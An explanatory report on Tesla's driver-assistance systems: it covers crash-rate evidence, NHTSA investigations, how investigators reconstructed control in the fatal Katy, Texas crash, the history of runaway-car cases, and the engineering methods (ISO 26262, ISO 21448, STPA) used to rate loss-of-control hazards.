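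This method avoids relying on the manufacturer's definitions, but insurers usually know only whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. If a fifth of a model's crashes would otherwise happen on miles where drivers use the software, and the software prevents 30 per cent of those, total crashes would fall by only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). Differences between owners could easily hide an effect that small. The studies also covered older and simpler systems than the ones Tesla sells now.

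ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* relies on research of this kind when it repeats that assisted driving has no proven benefit beyond mandatory crash-avoidance technology. That fairly describes what independent researchers have found, but it does not show that newer systems have no benefit. The crash reductions Tesla reports are large enough that some might remain after proper controls. To find out, outside researchers would need Tesla's trip-level data, with the time, weather, driver and vehicle age for each mile.

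Public crash records cannot show whether monitoring reduces crashes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified more American deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged. But the federal records are partly redacted, and they omit the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### The American defect investigations

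NHTSA can seek a recall if a particular defect creates an unreasonable risk, even in a car that is otherwise safer than average. It does not first have to prove that the system raises the overall crash rate.

NHTSA's first major investigation of Tesla's driver assistance dealt with driver monitoring. It began in 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped vehicles at emergency scenes, and led to a recall of about 2.03 million cars in December 2023. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update with more prominent alerts, additional checks and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

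Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving. NHTSA opened the one on *poor visibility* in October 2024 to determine whether the car detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver in time. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. That is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, including one death, and was still open in September.

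Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the reduced visibility or alert the driver until just before impact. In several, it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, and acknowledged that gaps in its data may have led it to under-report them. Better driver monitoring would help only partly, since an attentive driver may also fail to see the vehicle ahead when visibility is poor.

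The investigation of traffic violations began in October 2025 and covers 2.88 million cars. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of behaviour such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, and ETSC described it as ongoing in June 2026.

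An attentive driver can see a red light but may have very little time to tell that the car will not stop for it. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start braking 32 metres before the stop line. A driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared can wait until the car is 12 metres from the line. The car covers the 20 metres between those points in 1.4 seconds, and the attentive driver in the drifting-car example needed 1.3 seconds to react.

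## How crash investigators and the public decide who was in control

When a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver said the software had been driving and Tesla said he had overridden it. Both could be right about the same journey. To decide who was in control, investigators need to know what the software was doing, what the driver did, and what the driver meant to do. The driver's intention is much harder to find out than the other two.

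### The crash in Katy

The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food for DoorDash, was alone in a 2025 Model 3. At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June, the car sped along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, went straight on where the road ended at a junction, and broke through the front wall of a brick house. Martha Avila, 76, was standing in the front room and died of her injuries.

The first reports blamed the automation. The sheriff's office mentioned an "automated driving assistance system", and McClenagan (2026), in *Houston law firm says it plans to sue Tesla*, described a car "reportedly on autopilot". TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) makes clear that this account came from the driver's statement to deputies.

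Three days after the crash, Tesla's Elon Musk wrote on social media that the account made no sense because Full Self-Driving goes slowly through residential streets. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, added that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100 per cent, reached 73 mph and was still pressing the pedal after the impact. ABC News' *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode* (2026) reports that Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued both Tesla and the driver the next day.

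On 1 July prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, and FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* describe the sequence that investigators set out in court records:

1. At about 8:02 the driver finished a delivery. On video he walked normally and seemed alert.
2. The car slowed almost to a stop, and he pressed the accelerator to move it along.
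3. Full Self-Driving signalled for a left turn and began to steer left.
4. He pressed the accelerator again. The steering wheel turned to the right, and the car carried on towards the house.
5. The pedal reached 100 per cent. The car hit a kerb, left the ground and struck the house at about 73 mph.

Investigators found no braking in the final minute, no stuck pedal, no floor mat in the way and no mechanical fault.

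The NTSB's preliminary findings, published two weeks later as *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), say that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is investigating separately. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported a court date of 10 August, but no plea, verdict or final NTSB report seems to have followed by early December.

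### Why he pressed the accelerator

ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had "passed out". He said he remembered using Full Self-Driving on a highway, changing the music, looking at the navigation screen, and then crashing. Prosecutors disagree, and called him "completely sober, awake, and alert" in a bail motion that Covering Katy obtained.

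The car's data cannot establish why the driver pressed the accelerator. A pedal sensor measures how far the pedal has moved, and it would give the same reading whether the driver was racing, thought he was braking, or had slumped forward with his foot on the pedal. Other evidence makes some explanations more likely than others, but none of it is decisive.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
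|---|---|---|
| He meant to accelerate hard | He had already used the pedal to hurry the car along | He had no obvious reason to keep accelerating towards a house |
| He meant to brake | He kept pressing, and never touched the brake | He had used the accelerator normally moments earlier |
| He lost consciousness | His own account, and no attempt to brake or steer away | Tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack |
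| The car accelerated by itself | None reported | Investigators found no fault, and the pedal data show an input |

The medical tests weaken his account but don't disprove it, since someone who has fainted or briefly fallen asleep can have normal results an hour later. The timing is a bigger problem. If he finished a delivery at 8:02 and crashed at 8:03, his last clear memory of driving on the highway probably comes from before that delivery, during which he was walking about and looked well. He may have misremembered the order of events, or the crash may have erased some of his memory. Either way, the gap in his memory doesn't show when he lost consciousness, or whether he did.

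Police also found searches on his phone, such as "Tesla FSD too timid", made weeks before the crash. They help explain why he pressed the accelerator at the stop. Electrek points out that many owners do the same because the system waits longer than they would. But impatience with a slow car doesn't show that he wanted to drive down a cul-de-sac at 73 mph.

The final acceleration lasted about six seconds. If the car started at 10 mph and gained speed steadily, it would have covered roughly 110 metres, and a driver who braked at 8 metres per second squared at any time in the first four seconds could have stopped before the house. These figures are rough because the real pedal input rose gradually. A driver who was conscious and knew which pedal he was pressing probably had effective control for most of that time. A driver who had passed out had no control, and one who mistook the accelerator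 for the brake would have pressed harder as the car sped up.

The difference matters for the criminal case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Prosecutors can use the log to prove that the pedal went down, but they also have to persuade a jury about the driver's state of mind.

### What "overridden" leaves unexplained

Tesla's statement that the driver overrode the system was right about the accelerator pedal, but many readers probably took it to mean that the software was off, which the NTSB does not say. Under UN Regulation 171, a driver who presses the accelerator takes control of the speed, but the software may keep steering. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* makes a similar point about American Teslas, citing trial evidence from an earlier crash in Key Largo, Florida,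 which showed that pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control but not its steering. Its writer is unsure whether Full Self-Driving works the same way, but thinks "overridden" is probably at least somewhat misleading.

This does not explain why the steering wheel began to turn left for the junction and then turned right. The driver may have pulled it, or the software may have abandoned a turn that the car was taking too fast. Torque data from the steering column could help show which happened. The NTSB has published nothing about who was steering.

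Several news outlets went further than the NTSB. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) says the acceleration disabled the system. The headline of Fortune's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, claims that a human was "actually" steering. Both claims may turn out to be right, but neither appears in the preliminary report.

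Even if the software was still steering, it did not press the accelerator. The remaining question about Tesla is whether the car should have let the driver reach 73 mph on that street. The pedal-error control in UN Regulation 175 would probably not have helped, because no obstacle was right in front of the car when he pressed the pedal.

### What cars record

An **event data recorder** is a small memory, usually in the computer that fires the airbags, that saves the last few seconds of certain measurements when the car crashes. People often call it a black box, but it records far less than an aircraft's and stores no sound. American rules don't require cars to have one, but nearly all new cars do, and the rules set out what those recorders must save. For many years the minimum has been five seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second, including the car's speed, the accelerator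 position and whether the brake was on. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, though manufacturers have several years to comply.

Five seconds of data is too little for a crash like the one in Katy. The final press on the accelerator began about six seconds before impact, so a recorder that met only the older minimum would have missed the moment when the car stopped turning left. At two samples a second, a car going 70 mph travels 16 metres between samples, and a driver could tap the brake in that interval without it appearing in the data. The American minimum also doesn't require a record of whether driver assistance was on.

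Carmakers' logs fill many of these gaps. A modern Tesla stores camera video and data on steering, pedals, warnings and the state of its driver-assistance system. After a serious crash, it sends some of this to the company in what the lawyer for Avila's family called a "collision snapshot". The logs can cover minutes instead of seconds, which is probably how investigators in Katy could rule out any braking over a full minute.

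Level 3 cars have stricter recording requirements. Under UN Regulation 157, they must record when the automation switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and what caused it to switch off, such as the driver braking or steering. An investigator can then tell whether the driver or the automation was meant to be driving. A Level 2 crash can raise the same question, as the Katy crash shows, but the answer may depend on records that the manufacturer chose to keep.

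### Who can read the data

In the United States, a 2015 law makes the data in a car's event recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Anyone else normally needs the owner's consent or a court order, with exceptions such as federal safety investigations. The driver in Katy consented. Police and private experts can use commercial equipment to read the recorders in most makes of car, and Tesla sells a kit for reading the ones in its cars.

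The manufacturer's logs are harder to access because outsiders may need the company's help to decode them. After the Katy crash, Tesla's executives could tell the public how far the pedal had moved while the family's lawyer was still waiting for data. "We don't have it. We will request it," he told ABC News. A company that holds the evidence can also decide which parts to publish first. In the Key Largo case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

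The NTSB partly avoids this problem by making manufacturers parties to its investigations. Tesla and the sheriff's office, both parties in the Katy case, supply data and technical knowledge, and the NTSB writes the conclusions. Families and their lawyers cannot be parties, so they usually have to wait for the NTSB's published documents or get evidence through the courts.

### Checking the log against other evidence

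Covering Katy wrote that the NTSB had "independently confirmed" Tesla's account. The confirmation was independent in the sense that another organisation examined the data. But Tesla and the NTSB both relied on data that the car recorded, so a faulty pedal sensor could have led them to the same mistake.

Engineers have good reason to trust these sensors. An electronic accelerator normally has two, and the car reduces power if their readings disagree. A false reading of 100 per cent would require both to fail in a matching way. The gradual rise in Katy also looks more like a driver pressing the pedal than a short circuit. Investigators still look for evidence that doesn't come from the same electronics.

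Investigators can use video to estimate how fast a car was going. Suppose a doorbell camera records 15 frames a second, and a car takes nine or ten frames to travel between two gateposts 20 metres apart. That is 0.60 to 0.67 seconds, so the car was going 30 to 33 metres per second, or 67 to 75 mph. Video also shows whether the brake lights came on, which helps investigators check the brake data.

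*Physical traces* can show what the driver was doing. A driver who killed nine people in Seoul in July 2024 said his car had accelerated by itself. The car's recorder showed the accelerator almost fully down, and forensic examiners found marks on the sole of his right shoe that matched the accelerator pedal. The marks did not depend on the recorder, so a recorder fault is unlikely to explain both.

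Video alone often cannot show whether the driver or the software acted. In October 2026, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian crossing a motorway in Vallejo, California. *Une Tesla en mode Full Self-Driving tue un piéton de 71 ans* reports that police video shows the car braking and steering left before the impact. The driver said Full Self-Driving was on. Either he or the software could have braked and steered, and the police have not said whether the system contributed to the crash.

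### On, off and overridden

People who argue about these crashes often want to know whether the automation was on at impact. The answer can lead them to overestimate either the driver's control or the automation's.

In 2022 NHTSA published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for about eight seconds.

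Suppose a car is approaching a stopped fire engine at 30 metres per second and the software switches off 0.8 seconds before impact. The car is then 24 metres away and needs 56 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes at once. The automation was off at impact, but that does not explain the crash, because the software had already brought the car too close for the driver to stop in time.

NHTSA's data do not show that Tesla switched Autopilot off just before crashes to escape blame, although the agency's finding led some people to accuse the company of this. The software may disengage because it no longer has a safe path to follow, and switching off so late would not keep a crash out of the usual counts. Tesla says it counts any crash in which the system was on within five seconds of impact, and NHTSA's reporting order uses a 30-second window.

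A longer window, by contrast, can include crashes that the software had nothing to do with. If a driver takes control 25 seconds before a crash, drives on normally and then runs a red light, the crash still falls within NHTSA's window. No single cut-off can separate the software's mistakes from the driver's, so investigators have to work through the sequence of events.

| What someone says | What it tells us | What may also be true |
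|---|---|---|
| The system was on at impact | The software was still active in some way | The driver was controlling the speed, the steering or both |
| The system was on seconds before | The software may have brought the car into danger | The driver took over early enough to avoid the crash |
| The driver overrode the system | The driver's input replaced at least part of the software's | The software was still steering, or the driver did not mean to override it |

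All three statements may be true of the Katy crash. They also fit the Xiaomi crash in China, where the driver overrode the software a second after the warning, trying to avoid the barrier but probably too late. In Katy, however, the override itself seems to have created the danger.

### Toyota's runaway cars

People told stories of runaway cars long before software could steer. In August 2009 an off-duty police officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus sped out of control. A passenger had called emergency services to say the brakes were not working. Investigators found that the wrong type of floor mat had probably trapped the accelerator. Over the following months Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick.

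The recalls dealt with mechanical faults, but many owners suspected the electronics. Toyota had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine with sensors and a computer, and a software error could in principle open the throttle without leaving a trace. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for such an error. They spent ten months testing hardware and studying the software, and in February 2011 reported finding no electronic fault that could explain dangerous high-speed acceleration.

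NHTSA examined the data recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers reported sudden acceleration before a crash. In more than half of the crashes, the driver had not braked, which suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for the problem. But the NASA engineers wrote that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean one could not occur, because the system was too complex for them to test every combination of events.

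Two years later, an Oklahoma jury came to a different conclusion about one car. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when it failed to slow down. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a small memory error could stop one of the engine computer's programs and leave the throttle open, and that the safeguards would not reliably catch it. Philip Koopman, who later worked with Beth Osyk on the safety of supervised test cars, also testified against Toyota.

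Nobody showed that this error had occurred in Bookout's car, and it would have left no trace if it had. The car left long skid marks, which the plaintiffs said came from her pulling the parking brake. The marks are good evidence that she was trying to stop, but they don't show which pedal her foot was on, because someone pressing the accelerator by mistake may also reach for the parking brake. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could decide on further damages.

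The verdict and the NASA study conflict less than they seem to. NASA's engineers were looking for a fault they could demonstrate. The jury only had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash, and it heard from experts who had had more time with the code than NASA did. Neither result shows how often such a fault occurred, if it ever did.

Blaming the driver by default has its own dangers. In 2006 Koua Fong Lee's 1996 Camry ran into another car in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and three people died. Lee said he had been pressing the brake, but a jury convicted him and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. After news of Toyota's recalls, owners of similar cars gave similar accounts. In 2010 a judge ordered a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the case. In 2015 another jury found Toyota 60 per cent responsible for the crash. Lee's car was too old to have recorded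 which pedal he was pressing, and its accelerator controlled the throttle through an ordinary cable, without software.

### Complaints about Teslas

In January 2021 NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in Tesla cars, after finding that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal in every incident for which it had usable data. In 2023 a second petitioner asked NHTSA to look again, arguing that heavy demands on the car's 12-volt electrical system could make it accelerate by itself.

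On 4 December 2026 the agency rejected that petition too, which had asked for a recall of about 2.2 million cars. According to the decision, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, NHTSA found no basis for linking the theory to the reported incidents and called driver error the likely cause. NHTSA rejected a third petition, about cars that slow down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, in March 2026.

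Teslarati, a site that follows Tesla closely, concludes that the company has "proved" its cars have no such electronic defect. NHTSA words its finding more cautiously and says it will keep reviewing new incidents. But two reviews several years apart have reached the same conclusion, and the petitioners have not produced a car that shows the fault. The case against Tesla is therefore much weaker than the one against Toyota, where investigators found trapped and sticking pedals.

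We can learn little about automation from the decision, because all 23 incidents that NHTSA analysed happened in manual driving, according to 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026). The decision does make one explanation of the Katy crash, that the car accelerated by itself, a little less likely.

### How different people tell the story

After a crash, a company usually focuses on the last thing the driver did. Tesla's statements about the Katy crash dealt with the pedal, and they were accurate as far as anyone can tell. The family's lawsuit alleges that Tesla's systems were defective and failed to prevent the crash. This can be true even if the driver pressed the pedal, though Tesla's answer makes it much harder for the family to argue that the software drove into the house.

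The family's lawyer called the crash "preventable" five days after it happened, before he had seen the data. He also linked it to a rise in crashes involving autonomous vehicles, although a Level 2 Tesla is not autonomous.

Investigators tend to wait longer and claim less, but readers can easily misunderstand their figures. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, a Reuters report, counts nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths. NHTSA opens such an investigation because it suspects that the system was involved. The count already includes the Katy crash, and would still include it if the agency decided that the software was not at fault.

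Reporters have the least time and often the least evidence. Readers could learn that a Tesla on autopilot had killed a woman and then, within a month, that a human had been steering it all along. Reporters could avoid much of this confusion by stating where a claim comes from. "The driver told police that the system was on" was accurate on the first evening and still is. Attribution would also help in coverage of the Fairfield crash, where the driver said he had been asleep with the system on.

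Many cases end without a public finding. In February 2023 a Tesla Model S travelling at about 70 mph hit a fire engine that was blocking a Californian motorway, killing the Tesla's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. zougla.gr's *Η Tesla πλήρωσε για να κλείσει υπόθεση θανάτου με ενεργοποιημένο το Autopilot* reports that data from the wreck showed he had switched Autopilot on about 12 minutes before the crash. His family said that Tesla had exaggerated what the system could do, and Tesla said that he had ignored the car's warnings. The family and Tesla settled on confidential terms in 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

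## How engineers analyse loss of control before a car is sold

A carmaker's engineers have to analyse loss of control before it happens, whereas crash investigators start with a wreck and work back to what the driver and the software did. The engineers imagine ways someone could lose control of a car, estimate how bad each would be, and decide how much effort to put into preventing it. That decision depends partly on how well they expect the driver to cope.

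### Severity, exposure and controllability

The main method comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for **functional safety**. It covers harm caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a program crash. ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the software level*, one part of the standard, excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing has broken.

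Engineers combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0, so unlikely as to be incredible | E4, for example a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time |
| Controllability | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

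The ratings determine an **Automotive Safety Integrity Level**, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

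Suppose that lane-centring software suddenly turns the steering on a motorway at 120 kilometres per hour, for no reason.

1. The car could hit a barrier or another vehicle at high speed and kill someone, so the severity is S3.
2. Motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4.
3. If fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, the controllability is C3. The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the hazard gets level D.

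The standard's guidance uses C2 when between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers could cope, and C1 when at least 99 per cent could. If the engineers expect more of the driver and choose C2, the total falls to 9 and the hazard gets level C, even though the software and the motorway are the same.

The level affects which design and testing methods the standard recommends or requires, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. The level also affects how often the hardware may fail. The usual target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D, and less than one in 10 million at level C. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year could therefore have up to 3 such failures a year at level D and up to 30 at level C.

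This trade makes sense if the estimate of how often drivers correct a failure is right. If drivers correct at least 90 per cent of the 30 failures, no more than 3 end in a crash, which is as many as level D would allow if drivers corrected none. But if they correct only half, 15 end in a crash.

### One car with two assumed drivers

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for NHTSA, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) show how much hazard ratings depend on the assumed driver. They rated five hazards of a generic lane-centring system in 48 driving situations and kept the strictest rating for each hazard. For Level 2 cars they did this twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a driver who is distracted or otherwise unable to take over at once. They included the second case because drivers had reportedly misused such systems.

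| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and software | B | D |
| Lane centring interferes with another system | B | D |

Four of the five hazards move up two levels when the driver stops paying attention. Too much steering is rated level D whether or not the driver is attentive, so Becker and colleagues did not expect even an engaged driver to cope reliably. The drifting-car example fits this pattern, since an attentive driver could correct a slow drift but not a fast one.

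The number of computers a car needs can depend on whether the carmaker assumes an engaged driver. If two computers check each other, the system can detect a disagreement and switch off, but it cannot always identify which one is wrong. Switching off is safe only if someone is ready to steer. A third computer lets the system outvote the faulty one and keep steering. A carmaker that assumes an engaged driver can more easily justify the cheaper, two-computer design.

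Ratings also depend on which controls the driver can still use. If a faulty brake pulls the car sideways, the driver can still steer against it, so engineers may give this a lower level than the same movement caused by the steering itself. Even a fatal hazard can get a low level, such as A, if it is rare enough or easy enough to control.

ISO 26262 assumes an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* says that from Level 3 upwards the controllability rating will generally rise to C3, because the person may be unable to control the car at all. The choice of assumed driver therefore matters mostly at Level 2, where engineers can still count on the driver to supervise. Carmakers rarely publish their ratings, so outsiders usually can't tell which driver they assumed.

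### How many people have to cope

Engineers can test controllability instead of guessing it. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022) describes a process that a group of European carmakers, suppliers and researchers developed for Level 3 and 4 cars. Experts first judge a prototype, including its failures and its normal handovers. Later, members of the public try the car in "customer clinics", held in a laboratory, on a test track or on the road. Participants in the final tests should not know what is going to go wrong.

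The code sets no minimum number of participants, but one can calculate what a given number shows. If a share *p* of all drivers would cope, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. When 20 out of 20 cope, the lowest share that the test does not rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.86

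| Participants, all of whom cope | Share of drivers who can cope, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

The threshold for C2 is that 90 per cent of drivers could cope. Showing this takes 29 participants with no failures, or 46 with one, so a perfect result with 20 is not enough. Because one failure makes such a difference, engineers should decide before the test what would justify excluding a participant. Otherwise they may be tempted to find a reason afterwards to exclude someone who failed.

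Justifying a C1 rating for a hazard would take a test with nearly 300 people. Few companies could afford that for every failure on their list, which is presumably why Cao and colleagues also allow engineers to rate controllability by expert judgement.

### Whether test drivers resemble owners

The calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will drive the car, in the state they will be in when they drive it, but real samples are narrower. For example, *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of displays meant to help drivers deal with silent failures, recruited 48 people aged 23 to 42 through online posts and campus mailing lists. All had held a licence for at least two years, had driven at least 5,000 kilometres in the past year, and owned or knew about cars with driver assistance. They represent early buyers reasonably well, but not a 75-year-old who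 later inherits the car.

A wider range of ages would not solve the larger problem, which is that people in an experiment expect something to happen. Suppose that 99 per cent of alert drivers can correct a certain failure, but only 40 per cent of those who have stopped supervising. If a fifth of owners are in the second group at any moment, the share who cope on the road is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 40% = 87%.

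In a test with 29 alert participants, there is about a 75 per cent chance that all of them would keep control, and the engineers would then rate the failure C2. The correct rating for drivers on the road would be C3. Recruiting 299 alert participants would make the engineers more confident in their estimate, but it would still measure only how well alert drivers keep control.

The test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues suggest how large the difference could be. Only 72 per cent of their drivers avoided the object in the road, which would rate C3, and these drivers had been supervising for half an hour rather than commuting for six months.

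Engineers can make their tests more realistic by recruiting long-term owners, making the uneventful part of the drive longer, and counting only each participant's first failure. Participants are no longer naive after one failure, so 20 people who each face eight failures do not provide 160 independent surprises. But no test before sale can include people who have used the finished car for months. Cao and colleagues ask developers to consider how drivers adapt over time, and to check for lost skills, misuse and other long-term effects after the car goes on sale.

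### When nothing has broken

According to Xiaomi, the emergency braking in the SU7 that crashed at roadworks in China did not respond to cones or water-filled barriers. The system was not designed to recognise them, so it would not have braked for them even with every part working. Engineers who looked only for malfunctions could have missed this danger.

Such cases fall under a second standard, ISO 21448, on the **safety of the intended functionality**. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) says this standard addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is still inadequate. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages in a Level 2 car.

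Engineers look for the conditions in which the system performs badly, then improve it or restrict where it can operate. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), they reuse the severity, exposure and controllability classes from ISO 26262 and may set an acceptance criterion, such as the average distance between crashes. The likelihood of dangerous behaviour is the likelihood of difficult conditions multiplied by the likelihood that the car behaves dangerously in them.

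Suppose a car meets a stationary lorry against low sun once every 10,000 kilometres and fails to brake for one such lorry in 100, so that it fails once every million kilometres. If drivers correct 90 per cent of these failures, there is one crash every 10 million kilometres, but if they correct only 72 per cent, as on the test track, there is one every 3.6 million. A company whose limit was one crash every 8 million kilometres would approve the car under the first assumption and reject it under the second.

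Engineers can calculate this only for conditions they have thought of. ISO (2022) therefore separately covers the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, and problems that appear once cars are in use. Testing alone is a slow way to find unknown scenarios. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause less than one crash in 10 million kilometres, a company would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without such a crash.

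UN Regulation 171 takes a similar approach to some known limits of Level 2 systems. If a car cannot detect that it has passed one of its declared limits, the manufacturer must document this and explain to the approval authority why it does not make the system unsafe. The manufacturer's explanation might again assume that the driver is watching.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied ISO 21448 to a generic Level 3 motorway system. The driver of such a system does not have to watch the road, so engineers cannot rely on the driver to make up for what the sensors miss.

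### Looking for unsafe actions

Some accidents happen although every part works and each part alone is good enough. **System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) looks for these by treating the driver, the software and the car as a set of control loops. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives its four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent.
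2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each could come about.

A controller can create a hazard by failing to take a necessary action, taking an action when it does harm, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. For example, a car might fail to brake for a lorry or brake for a shadow, both of which are dangerous.

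Becker and colleagues also used STPA on their lane-centring system. They found 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them by the driver, and 1,005 possible causes. About 600 of the causes were outside disturbances or harmful interactions with other parts of the vehicle, and only 29 were software errors. A search confined to faulty software would have missed most of these causes, although the counts depend on how finely an analyst divides the causes and do not measure how likely each one is.

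One of the unsafe actions was lane centring switching off when it detected that the driver was not engaged. The analysis assumed it would do this as a safety measure, since a disengaged driver should not be using it, but switching off then may leave nobody steering.

### A car that nobody is steering

The same thing can happen to an attentive driver. Suppose a car with lane centring is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour (30 metres per second). The software resumes by itself after a small steering correction, but after a larger one an icon on the display turns grey and the software stays on stand-by until the driver presses a button.

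| Time | What happens | What the driver believes | What the software has recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The driver swerves around a piece of tyre | "I am steering" | Driver steering |
| 1.5 s | The driver relaxes, with the car pointing one degree towards a barrier 1.5 m away | "The car is steering again" | Driver steering |
| 4.4 s | The car reaches the barrier | "The car is steering" | Driver steering |

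One degree off course, the car drifts sideways at about 0.5 metres per second (30 × sin 1°), so it reaches the barrier 2.9 seconds after the driver relaxes. The driver could take control at any point before then, but sees no need to until the drift becomes obvious.

In STPA, each controller acts on a **process model**, its picture of what it is controlling. Here the driver's model is out of date because a grey icon is easy to miss, and the software's is out of date because the software does not check whether anyone is still turning the wheel. The wheel, motor, display and software all work as specified, so a search for faulty components would find nothing.

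The analysis leads to a new requirement. If the driver overrides the software and then stops steering, the software must either sound an alarm or resume steering. But a torque sensor can fail to detect a light, steady grip, so some drivers would hear false alarms or feel the software pull on a wheel they were holding.

*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* also applies STPA to handovers. Its unsafe cases include a driver who does not request control and a system that does not respond to a driver's request. In the second case, the driver knows what is wrong, so paying more attention would not help.

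### Six ways to lose control

Sorting scenarios by where they begin helps engineers choose a method, and shows how much an override can do.

| Origin | Example | Main method | What the driver's override can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A steering sensor fails | ISO 26262 | Works if the driver's input still reaches the wheels in time |
| Perception error | A camera misreads a lane marking | ISO 21448 | Works if the driver notices in time |
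| Conflicting inputs | The driver swerves and lane keeping steers back | STPA | Depends on whose input the car gives priority |
| Driver incapacity | The driver falls asleep or has a seizure | ISO 21448 for foreseeable misuse, plus driver monitoring | Nothing |
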